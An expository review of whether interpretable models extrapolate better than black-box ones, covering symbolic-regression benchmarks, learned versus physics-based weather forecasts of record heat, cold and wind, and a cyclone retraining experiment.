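The test used 400 synthetic functions, with inputs spread up to 16 times as widely as the training data. Without any reward for brevity (λ = 0), the search fitted best inside the training range but did worse than the others beyond eight times the training scale. On ordinary test data, its formulas averaged 67 symbols and stayed within 0.1% of the true values on 33% of the functions. With λ = 0.1, they averaged 40 symbols and met that standard on 21%. A very strong preference for brevity (λ = 1) could lead to a poor fit.

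The shorter formulas were therefore less accurate on familiar cases and more accurate on distant ones, which resembles the claim on a small scale. But the same program produced both the shorter and the longer formulas, so the comparison doesn't measure E_B(d). The shorter formulas also became the more accurate ones only far from the training data.

Shojaee and colleagues include one example with a black box, XGBoost, which is a boosted ensemble of decision trees. They trained on 200 points from x² sin x between −2 and 2 and tested up to ±5. XGBoost's predictions stay constant beyond its last threshold, so at x = 5 it would predict at most about 3.6, while the true value is −24. The formula search did much better, but on this function almost any model whose predictions kept curving outside the training range could have beaten a constant.

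Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *ViSymRe*, using standard collections of short formulas. They added noise to the training data and doubled the input range for the test. A neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine all fitted very well inside the training range, but their errors rose sharply outside it. The symbolic programs had smaller errors outside the range, though for most of them the typical error was still much larger than inside it. Li, Yin and colleagues attribute this to formulas that had partly fitted the noise.

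*Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) doubles the range in the same way, and its results include a good example of how little such a test may reveal. On one problem with two inputs, PySR returned

tanh(cosh x₀ − 1.04) + tanh(cosh x₁ − 1.04).

The paper's own program, SeTGAP, returned 2 minus two fractions with fourth powers in their denominators. The two formulas are entirely different explanations, and at most one has the right form. But both approach 2 when the inputs are large, so a test far outside the training range would hardly distinguish them.

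These comparisons also used fairly weak black-box models. Martius and Lampert's standard networks had at most 50 units per layer, and the other black boxes were mostly general-purpose methods whose predictions stay constant or return to an average outside the training data. The tests show that formulas beat these particular designs, but they don't establish the smallest error that any black box could reach.

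### How often the search finds the formula

Averaging over only the successful searches makes discovered equations look better than a user should expect. Over 20 runs with one version of their penalty, Kim and colleagues' network found x³ in 30% of runs, x² + sin(2πy) in 20% and exp(−x²) in 5%. They argue that one success is enough, because a program can pick the right formula from the runs by its simplicity and its error on the wider range. That is a sensible way to look for a law, but a fair comparison would let the black-box model use the wider range too.

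Recent programs get language models to propose formulas, but a language model may simply remember a textbook law. The benchmark *LLM-SRBench* (2025) addresses this with 239 problems. In 111 of them, a known physical equation appears in an unfamiliar form, for example solved for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), which tests a newer program on this benchmark, describes how the invented equations are made. A language model suggests terms, and the benchmark's designers combine them into equations, check that each one is solvable, new and plausible to an expert, and then compute data from it.

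The best system that *LLM-SRBench* compared in early 2025 scored 31%. *SymbolicLM* (2026) reports strong results on the rearranged equations, so the best programs may now score higher. It says these results go "beyond the training distribution", but this refers to new equation-finding tasks, not to the formulas' accuracy on inputs outside the range of the data, which is what the claim is about.

Noise makes the search even harder. Two of the programs that Li, Yin and colleagues compared almost never recovered the exact formula at the highest noise level.

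### Data that come from a formula

Almost all of these benchmarks favour legible models because the experimenter picks a short formula and computes the data from it. A legible model with no error at any distance from the training data therefore exists, and any search that finds it must outperform a black-box predictor far enough out. Someone who doubts that the phenomenon they study has a short law learns little from that result.

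Many of the formulas do describe nature and not just a programmer's choice. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, include 119 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Including them helps, but they are in the lectures because physicists found them and because they are short enough to teach, so they are not a fair sample of the relations a scientist might want to predict.

A program can still fail these benchmarks even when there is a formula to find, as the triple-product task and the scores on *LLM-SRBench* show. A formula that is almost right may also extrapolate as badly as a black box. The benchmarks therefore measure how often a search can identify an existing law, which matters to a scientist with limited, noisy data.

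Tests on data generated by a known short formula are good evidence for conditional reversal, because the experimenter knows the formula independently of the test. They are almost no evidence for reversal in general, which has to be tested on data that no short formula generated.

A learned model can extrapolate better than a formula when a network generates the target values. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) fits polynomials to the output of a trained network. The polynomials could match that output closely on familiar inputs and poorly on unfamiliar ones. Whether the formula or the learned model extrapolates better depends heavily on which one resembles the source of the data.

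### Real data with no known law

Martius and Lampert included one set of physical measurements, the energies of one X-ray line for different chemical elements. To a good approximation, the energy grows as the square of the atomic number (Moseley's law), but heavier elements need corrections, and no exact short formula exists. The models learned from elements up to number 91 and predicted numbers 92 to 100, only about 10% beyond the training data. The equation learner's formula did about as well as one black box, support vector regression, and much better than another, the standard network.

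*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest comparison of this sort. It uses nine datasets from science and engineering. Six concern materials and molecules, with targets such as melting temperature, band gap and concrete strength. The targets in the other three are the weight of a fish, the noise of an airfoil, and the number of rings in an abalone shell, which gives the animal's age.

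Their legible model is about as simple as possible. A program raises the input variables to various powers or takes their logarithms, multiplies between two and five of the results together, and repeats this 500,000 times. It keeps the product that correlates best with the target on a separate validation set. A straight line through that single feature then makes the predictions, so only a slope and an intercept remain to fit. For concrete, one of the best features was

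(cement^1/2 × age^1/4) / (fine aggregate^1/2 × water^3/2).

An engineer can read this and see that more cement and more time go with stronger concrete, and more water with weaker.

The comparison models were a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer, which received all the original input variables. For the interpolation tests, Muckley and colleagues split the data at random. For extrapolation, they sorted each dataset into three to ten clusters of similar cases and assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing. They repeated each kind of split ten times per dataset. Their error measure is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true values in the test set, so a model that always predicted the test-set average would score 1.

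| | Random split | New clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, one-feature line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Median error, black boxes | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Contests won by the line | 13% | about 40% |

*Results from Muckley and colleagues, with the differences and ratios calculated from their medians.*

The accuracy gap between legible and black-box models narrowed by either measure, but on average the legible models did not overtake the black-box ones. This supports the weakest version of the claim but not a general reversal, although the clusters may not have been distant enough for a crossover to appear.

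The gap closed mainly because the black boxes got worse. Their median error more than doubled, while that of the one-feature lines rose by about a fifth. A model with an error of 0.81 or 0.77 accounts for only 34% or 41% of the variance in the test set, so neither would be much use for many purposes. Part of the rise may come from the measure, which divides the error by the spread of the test set. A cluster of similar cases often has a smaller spread than the whole dataset, which makes the same error look larger. This affects the difference between the models' errors but not their ratio.

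The comparison also favoured the lines in a less obvious way. In the extrapolation tests, the validation set consisted of clusters absent from the training set. The program chose the feature that performed best on those clusters, whereas the black boxes never learned from them. Busemeyer and Wang recommend a similar method, choosing between models under conditions different from those used for fitting. This is good practice, but the black boxes did not get the same benefit. In the random splits, the validation data resembled the training data, so the lines' advantage was largest in the extrapolation tests, where the accuracy lost by using a legible model was also smaller.

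The black boxes were probably not the best available either. Muckley and colleagues left the forest and the network at the default settings of a standard software library, reasoning that tuning often improves interpolation at the expense of extrapolation. This concern is reasonable, but the defaults suit some of the datasets badly. The network makes at most 200 passes through the data, which at the default batch size means it adjusts its weights at most 200 times on a dataset of 158 fish. The medians also pool the forest and the network, although E_B(d) should come from whichever is better on familiar cases. The simple models would most likely have trailed a stronger black box by more than 5% on the new clusters.

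The results behind this average varied widely between datasets. For fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, the one-feature line almost always beat the black boxes on new clusters. In both datasets, a single feature had a squared correlation above 0.85 with the target. Muckley and colleagues suggest using this correlation as a rough guide to when a simple line will extrapolate well. But they calculated it from all the data, including the test clusters, so someone with only the training data could not rely on the same number.

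The winning formula for fish multiplies the square of one length by the square root of a ratio and by the logarithm of the width. It makes sense that a product of lengths does well, since fish weight should grow roughly with volume. But the logarithm of a width depends on the unit, so the formula would change its form if someone measured the fish in inches. The formula summarizes these fish readably and extrapolated well, but it can't be the kind of law that follows from units or symmetry.

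Muckley and colleagues also gave the discovered feature to the black-box models as an additional input. In most cases, this either improved the models' extrapolation or made no difference.

Tests on other real data suggest that the formulas' main problem may be a poor fit to familiar cases. Li, Yin and colleagues ran symbolic programs on 12 datasets with no known formula, chosen so that a simple linear model could not solve them. All the programs scored rather low, and two had a median R² close to zero. Where a formula fits familiar data poorly, the black box starts far ahead, so the formula can overtake it only further from the training data, if at all.

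### Accurate orbits without a law of force

So far, the black-box models have mostly been small and trained on modest amounts of data. With enough data, a large network might learn the law in a form no one could read. It could then extrapolate as well as the formula does.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's mechanics. The model was very accurate at predicting where planets go next. The researchers gave it a small amount of information about a new task and watched how it extrapolated. The idea is that so little information leaves most of the answer open, so the model has to fill the gap with assumptions it already has. If those assumptions were Newtonian, the model should lean towards the correct forces.

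When Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to describe the forces that the model predicted, they got what they call a "nonsensical force law". More data did not solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that gravitational forces failed to emerge even in a transformer the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on 20 billion tokens (the units into which such models divide their data).

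One can predict orbits well without knowing anything about force. A lone planet retraces the same ellipse, so the shape of the ellipse and the planet's changing speed along it are enough to give every future position. Kepler described the planets this way before Newton explained why they move as they do. But this description is not enough when something disturbs the system. For example, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape if its star suddenly lost half its mass, which one could not work out from a catalogue of ellipses.

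Vafa and colleagues show that excellent predictions on familiar cases are weak evidence that a model has found the law behind them. This makes failure on unfamiliar cases more likely, though how badly the transformer would fail depends on what changes. They did not compare the transformer with a formula on unfamiliar orbits, so their result gives no value for G(d).

*From Kepler to Newton* looks to inductive biases to explain why Newtonian forces did not emerge in a transformer. These biases are the preferences that a network's design and training give it for some patterns over others. If the right biases can lead a transformer to Newton's law, a black box could extrapolate as well as the formula while remaining as hard to interpret as before.

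## Record heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasting allows a much larger test. Learned models and physics-based simulators forecast the same hours at the same places, so researchers can compare them on millions of cases, none of which were generated from a short formula. However, the interpretable models in this comparison are simulators rather than compact laws.

### How the two kinds of forecast work

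The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs HRES (High RESolution forecast), which meteorologists widely regard as the leading physics-based model. Each run starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines new observations with a recent short forecast. HRES then solves the equations of motion in small time steps, up to ten days ahead, on a grid with points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels.

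GraphCast also starts from a gridded estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, but it uses a neural network instead of the equations. From that state, the network predicts the state six hours later. Feeding the output back in gives the state after twelve hours, and 40 such steps cover ten days. Pangu-Weather chains networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and FuXi uses a separate network for each five-day stretch.

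Their developers trained all three on ERA5, a reanalysis (a gridded reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model). Training adjusts the weights to make the average error small, usually measured as squared error. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that nothing explicitly forces these networks to obey physical laws. Physics still influences them indirectly, because an earlier version of ECMWF's simulator helped produce ERA5.

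### HRES ahead on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran the first systematic test on record-breaking weather. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month at every land point on the ERA5 grid outside Antarctica. Any value beyond these limits in 2020 counted as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Even the heat records make up less than 0.1% of that year's cases, so they hardly affect an average over all cases. One heatwave can also set records at many neighbouring points, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

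Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). For wind, all three learned models did better than HRES at nearly every lead time. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at nearly all lead times, and the gap was widest at short lead times.

The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the outcome beat the old record, as though their forecasts had a soft cap near each place's previous extreme. HRES's error on cold records barely changed with the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records by much less than the learned models did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

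The result also held in 2018, when the tropical Pacific was warming towards El Niño rather than cooling towards La Niña, as it did in 2020. It held with records defined over a 31-day window around each date instead of a calendar month, and with only the largest exceedance per month kept at each point.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether picking cases by their outcome distorted the comparison. They calculated precision, the share of forecast records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Shifting all forecasts up or down raises one and lowers the other, but at equal recall HRES had higher precision than GraphCast. HRES also had smaller errors when they looked only at cases where both it and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred.

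### Why an average falls short

The main objection is that a model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 36 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 33 °C, although 33 °C will not happen.

Suppose temperatures at some place follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from normal, and that 80% of their variance is predictable. The outcome is then y = m + e, where m is the predictable part, with variance 0.8, and e is the unpredictable part, with variance 0.2. The ideal forecast is m. Among all days with a given outcome y, that forecast averages

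E[m | y] = 0.8y.

When the outcome is 3 standard deviations from the mean, the ideal forecast averages 2.4, and when the outcome is 4, it averages 3.2. The shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, from 0.6 to 0.8, even though this forecast has no cap and can't be improved. The forecast is also unbiased, since the outcome averages 2.4 on days when the forecast is 2.4. The shortfall appears only because choosing days by their outcome favours days when the unpredictable part happened to be large.

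Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a version of this without assuming a bell curve. For any state of the forecaster's knowledge, an ideal average forecast falls short of the outcomes above a threshold, and raising the threshold can't make the shortfall smaller. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also shows that sorting forecasts by outcome makes well-calibrated ones look too mild. A bias that grows with the margin by which a record is broken is therefore poor evidence that a model extrapolates badly.

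But this does not explain why HRES did better. A simulator could capture the same predictable part m and add a realistic unpredictable part of its own. It would then forecast extremes as often as they happen, but often on the wrong days, because the added part is unrelated to what the atmosphere went on to do. On days when the outcome was 3, its forecast would also average 2.4, and its typical error would be 0.85 standard deviations, against 0.72 for the ideal average.

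HRES's advantage on records must therefore have another source. The learned models may be worse than an ideal average, or HRES may contain more information about records, tend towards extreme forecasts, or benefit from the way the errors were measured. Zhang and colleagues also found the widest gap at short lead times, where averaging should matter least. If 95% of the variance is predictable, as it might be a day or two ahead, the ideal forecast for an outcome of 3 averages 2.85, so averaging adds little error.

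### Misses and false alarms

A model that tends to predict extremes has an advantage in any test restricted to record-breaking events that happened, because the test leaves out false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), by Lerch and colleagues, gave this problem its name. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error. Zhang also led the earlier study. The team used forecasts for 2022, started every model from ECMWF's operational analyses and compared the forecasts with those same analyses. Aurora is another learned model.

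| | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records missed | 47% | 70% | 73% |
| Heat records forecast that did not occur | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Cold records missed | 49% | 70% | 65% |
| Cold records forecast that did not occur | 46% | 37% | 22% |
| Wind records missed | 62% | 91% | 90% |
| Wind records forecast that did not occur | 62% | 68% | 36% |

*Results from Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, pooled over lead times from 1 to 10 days. The percentages for forecasts that did not come true are shares of all the records each model forecast.*

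HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, and this overprediction probably accounts for some of its lead on heat records. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so its lead on those needs a different explanation.

The ranking depended on the score. On observed records alone, HRES generally came first, as in the earlier study. On a squared-error score that also counts false alarms, HRES ranked well behind the learned models at longer lead times, and false alarms made up 65% to 86% of the total. But that score is also biased, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and because the forecast that minimizes it is again the average outcome, which the learned models are trained to predict.

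A fairer method converts each model's forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, by replacing each forecast value with the spread of outcomes that occurred when the model forecast that value. This removes any consistent bias and keeps the information in the forecast. By this measure, neither side consistently led in 2022. Aurora had the best score for heat at ten days, Aurora and GraphCast did better than HRES on cold at medium and long lead times, and the differences on wind shrank as lead time grew. The earlier paper by Biegert, Allen and colleagues used the same method on forecasts for 2020 and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings. Both papers fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so the results show each model's potential, not forecasts that anyone could have issued at the time.

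### Two versions of the truth

Nobody measures the temperature at every grid point, so researchers compare forecasts with either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The two differ a great deal at the extremes. When Zhang and colleagues switched from ERA5 to the operational analysis, the number of wind records in 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235.

The main comparison followed common practice by measuring the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. Because ERA5 was also used to select the record cases, this probably helped HRES. Cases selected for their extreme ERA5 values will include many where ERA5 is somewhat too extreme. The learned models are then measured against the exaggerated value, while HRES is not.

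Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and measured every model against both references.

| Cases, 48 hours ahead | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | ERA5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| | ECMWF analysis | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| Heat records | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| | ECMWF analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
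| Cold records | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| | ECMWF analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Wind records | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| | ECMWF analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

*Root-mean-square errors from Van Velthoven and colleagues, in kelvin for temperature and metres per second for wind. ERA5 defines the records in every row.*

Which model has the lower temperature error depends on the reference, on ordinary days as well as on records. With mixed references, as in the original study, HRES and GraphCast have similar errors on all cases (0.96 and 0.98) but very different errors on heat records (0.87 and 1.42). It would be odd for HRES to forecast unprecedented heat more accurately than ordinary weather. When the ECMWF analysis also defines the records, HRES's error on heat records rises to 1.16, which suggests that much of its apparent accuracy came from mixing the references.

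The precision and recall results change in the same way. Van Velthoven and colleagues combined the two into a score between 0 and 1. For heat records, GraphCast scored 0.47 and HRES 0.29 in ERA5, but GraphCast scored 0.40 and HRES 0.53 in the ECMWF analysis.

Zhang and colleagues also measured HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, the ECMWF analysis, and HRES still had smaller errors on records. This is better evidence than a comparison with mixed references, but it again covers only observed records, and the analysis comes from the same forecasting system as HRES.

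The result for wind was different. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records under both references, and it still did when the ECMWF analysis defined the records.

### Ensembles on record heat

Most of these difficulties come from judging single-number forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together represent the probabilities of different outcomes. If 20 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a record is 40%. ECMWF makes its ensemble by running a simulator from slightly different starting states. Learned ensembles come from networks that generate many plausible futures instead of one average.

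The Brier score for such a forecast is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the true chance of a record is 20%. A forecaster who says 20% can expect a score of 0.16, and one who exaggerates and says 60% can expect 0.32. This makes it a proper score, one whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The average covers all cases, including those without a record, so exaggeration brings no advantage.

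Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because the ensembles train on the same historical data. Two preprints from October 2026 tested this.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's ensemble. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% lower than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Both learned ensembles also scored better at all the other lead times tested, from 12 to 120 hours, and for less extreme heat.

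Between 39% and 45% of the observed heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles. During the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than any member of ECMWF's ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

A simple statistical correction removes part of ECMWF's deficit. Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, adjusting their average and widening their spread. Applied to the 2022 forecasts, it lowered the Brier score for records by 14% and cut the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member to between 9% and 16%. The learned ensembles still had better Brier scores.

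The study also looked at HRES, a single forecast run on a finer grid than ECMWF's ensemble. On more than 80% of the records, it predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble average. Wessel and colleagues say HRES did well on observed records because a single run does not shrink towards the average. That can't be the whole explanation, because a run that differed from the average only by chance would be hotter than it on about half of those days. The finer grid may also help, or the ensemble may be too cool.

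Some of these "records" were within the range of the learned models' training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the extremes of 1979 to 2017, but the training data of WeatherNext 2 run to 2021. A temperature in 2022 could beat the 1979 to 2017 maximum and still be lower than one from 2019 in the training data.

The choice of reference dataset also matters here. The main results use ECMWF's analysis. Under the study's definition, that analysis and ERA5 each contain more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead, and at 72 hours they had worse Brier scores for records than ECMWF's ensemble. An older learned ensemble, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, did worst when measured against ECMWF's analysis but clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when measured against ERA5. Learned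 models evidently pick up the peculiarities of the dataset they train on.

Wessel and colleagues compared the 2022 forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% lower than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% lower. This comparison doesn't depend on which gridded dataset is better, but it isn't fully independent of them, because both ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis take in data from these stations.

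### Deeper than the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles in 2022, for heat, cold and wind and from two to ten days ahead. Their records run to 2021, which avoids the problem of records that the training data had already surpassed. They then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps of local variability, the measure of depth described earlier. Their main score is

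∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where u is the threshold, x the observed value and F(z) the forecast probability of a value no higher than z. The term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if the observed value was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. In effect, the integral adds up Brier scores for every temperature above the threshold, so a forecast needs the right probability of a record and also of how far the temperature will exceed it. The integral runs the other way for cold.

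Measured against ERA5 at 48 hours, the learned ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18% to 34% on heat at the old record. At a depth of 2, the lead was 55% to 62%. This is the opposite of what a cap on learned forecasts would predict, but several details weaken it:

- Only 28 heat cases in the whole year reached a depth of 2, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.
- Much of the gain came from cases without a record. At the old record, these accounted for about 99% of the gain for WeatherNext 2 and for 54% to 58% for the other three. At a depth of 2, three of the four learned ensembles had worse scores than ECMWF's on the 28 cases themselves.
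- ECMWF's ensemble gave such deep heat records about eight times as much probability as their frequency in ERA5 warranted. The learned ensembles ranged from about two thirds of the right amount to two and a half times too much.

Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it doesn't by itself show that a model can forecast an unprecedented heatwave well. The excess records in ECMWF's forecasts may also come from using ERA5 as the reference. If ECMWF's simulator runs slightly hotter than ERA5 in some region, it will repeatedly exceed ERA5's heat records there even when it forecasts the weather correctly.

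For cold, the four learned ensembles led by 34% to 41% at the old record and by 20% to 42% at a depth of 2. There were 203 cases at that depth, and all four ensembles did better than ECMWF's on the cold events themselves. WeatherNext 2's average loss on those events was about half of ECMWF's.

For wind records at 48 hours, three of the learned ensembles were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model on a coarse grid, was 29% worse. The three ensembles' advantage shrank for deeper records and longer lead times. At ten days and a depth of 2, two of them were about 5% worse than ECMWF's, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

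Many of these rankings changed when the reference was ECMWF's analysis. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on that analysis, was 31% better than ECMWF's ensemble on temperature over all cases. The other three, trained only on ERA5, were 43% to 61% worse. Those three generally fell behind the ensemble at the old heat record but, with few exceptions, moved ahead again at greater depths beyond it.

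### What the November review excluded

In a review completed in November 2026, Messori and colleagues concluded instead that physics-based models keep the advantage on record-breaking events. They searched a database of published research at the end of October and kept 73 papers, only a handful of which deal with records. Their conclusion depends mainly on the work of Zhang and colleagues, with some support from studies of single events.

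The review excluded preprints, so it left out both October ensemble studies and the two papers by Biegert's group on scoring. Relying on peer-reviewed work is reasonable, particularly when the preprints are a few weeks old, but here it excluded most of the evidence on ensembles. The reviewers note that almost all published tests on records used models that predict a single number and were trained on squared error, and they mention contrasting results in unpublished work. Their verdict is best read as applying to that older type of model.

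Results for individual events in the review are more mixed than its overall conclusion. In the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally, but less accurate over the whole region and period. HRES was worse at forecasting the sharp drop in temperature afterwards. In a 2023 heatwave in northern China, a learned ensemble gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble, although the averages of both ensembles were too low in the northeast.

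When a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States in December 2022, the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models placed the front more accurately than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models blurred the sudden change at its edge. Researchers suspect that the learned models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually travel.

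The review also describes an early experiment in which a neural network reproduced a simple chaotic system almost perfectly after training on all of its behaviour. When the experimenters left part of that behaviour out of the training data, the network failed badly on that part. A local temperature record is a much milder test for a model trained on the whole globe.

### What remains of the reversal

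Little of the original finding still holds for heat. It holds for single-number forecasts judged on observed records against ECMWF's analysis, but it reverses against ERA5. When probability forecasts are judged with proper scores, a learned ensemble has beaten ECMWF's against each of the gridded references, and station measurements give the same result. This comparison covers only the 2022 version of one simulator, and ECMWF has since refined its grid. The 28 most extreme cases are too few to show which kind of model is better at exceptional heat, and forecasting in a lastingly warmer climate is a separate test.

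There is less evidence on cold, but it also suggests that there is no general reversal. The ranking of the single-number models again depends on the reference. Only Van Velthoven and colleagues tested ensembles on cold records. The learned ensembles did better on the events themselves, which is more convincing than a gain from avoided false alarms. However, two of the four learned ensembles lost that lead in some comparisons against ECMWF's analysis, so the result needs testing on a second year and confirmation by another group.

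The reversal holds up best for wind. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever dataset defined the records or measured the errors, and it did not forecast too many records when compared with ECMWF's analysis. The learned ensembles had smaller and less consistent leads on wind than on temperature. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at cases where both HRES and a learned model forecast a wind record, the learned models were more accurate against ERA5, and the results against ECMWF's analysis were mixed. The study's grid points are about 170 km apart at the equator, too far to capture local peaks and gusts.

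Learned models may underestimate record winds for reasons other than extrapolation. Strong winds often occur in narrow bands, and a model that cannot predict exactly where the band will be forecasts a broad area of moderate wind, even if it was trained on many storms of the same strength. Messori and colleagues found that physics-based models also usually do better on peak winds in storms within the range of past experience, and the same holds for the intensity of tropical cyclones. If learned models underestimate winds in familiar storms too, the novelty of a record is probably not the main reason they underestimate record winds.

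## Tropical cyclones stronger than any in the training data

The tests on records used whatever unprecedented weather occurred in a given year. The training data often contained comparable weather from other places, and nobody could tell how the same network would have done if it had been trained on events like the record itself. An experimenter can find out by training the same network with and without the strongest events. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific.

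A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it. A network that had learned from weak cyclones how pressure, wind and moisture are linked might still forecast a strong one, because the same physics operates in both.

### Retraining without the strong storms

The experiment used FourCastNet, a network that describes the atmosphere with 20 variables and, like GraphCast, forecasts in six-hour steps. It was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre. Average sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and a lower central pressure means a stronger storm.

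For each moment in the training data, they found the lowest pressure anywhere in the tropics. In about a quarter of the samples it was below 988 hPa, which in ERA5 roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. They then prepared five versions of the data:

- all the samples;
- no sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which removed 25% of the data;
- a control of the same size, with random samples removed but every strong storm kept;
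- no sample with a strong storm in the western Pacific;
- no sample with a strong storm in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, starting from different random weights, for 25 networks in all. Each took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors.

The test cases were 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, but the label applies only within ERA5, and more than 20 real storms reached that category in those years. One of the 20 never happened and was generated by mistake by the simulator behind ERA5, according to the paper's *Supporting Information* (2025). Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states. For each version of the training data, the networks made 5,100 forecasts from each stage of storm growth that the team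 tested.

Hurricane Lee, in September 2023, shows the typical result. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, in *SIAM News*, put its lowest pressure in ERA5 at about 960 hPa. The networks trained on all the data and those trained on the control forecast the rapid strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts went below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first, then strengthened again very slowly and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

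The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day. After that, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable and was about to break down.

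The control networks were also trained on a quarter fewer samples, but they forecast the storms about as well as the networks trained on the full data, so a simple shortage of data cannot be the cause.

The three groups of networks had similar errors on global weather, tropical weather, the tracks of the 20 storms and the strength of weaker cyclones, so a forecaster could not have seen the problem in the usual scores. An ensemble wouldn't have helped with Lee either, because all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms gave the same wrong answer.

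### What the cut did to the remaining data

Removing the strong storms probably made the failure sharper than a natural gray swan would. Part of FourCastNet's training compares its predictions with the next two states, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two samples before each strong storm. No remaining example shows a storm crossing 988 hPa. Whenever a storm in the reduced data is at 990 hPa, it stays above 988 hPa for at least the next 12 hours. A network that learned this pattern would slow a storm's strengthening near 988 hPa, as the retrained networks did.

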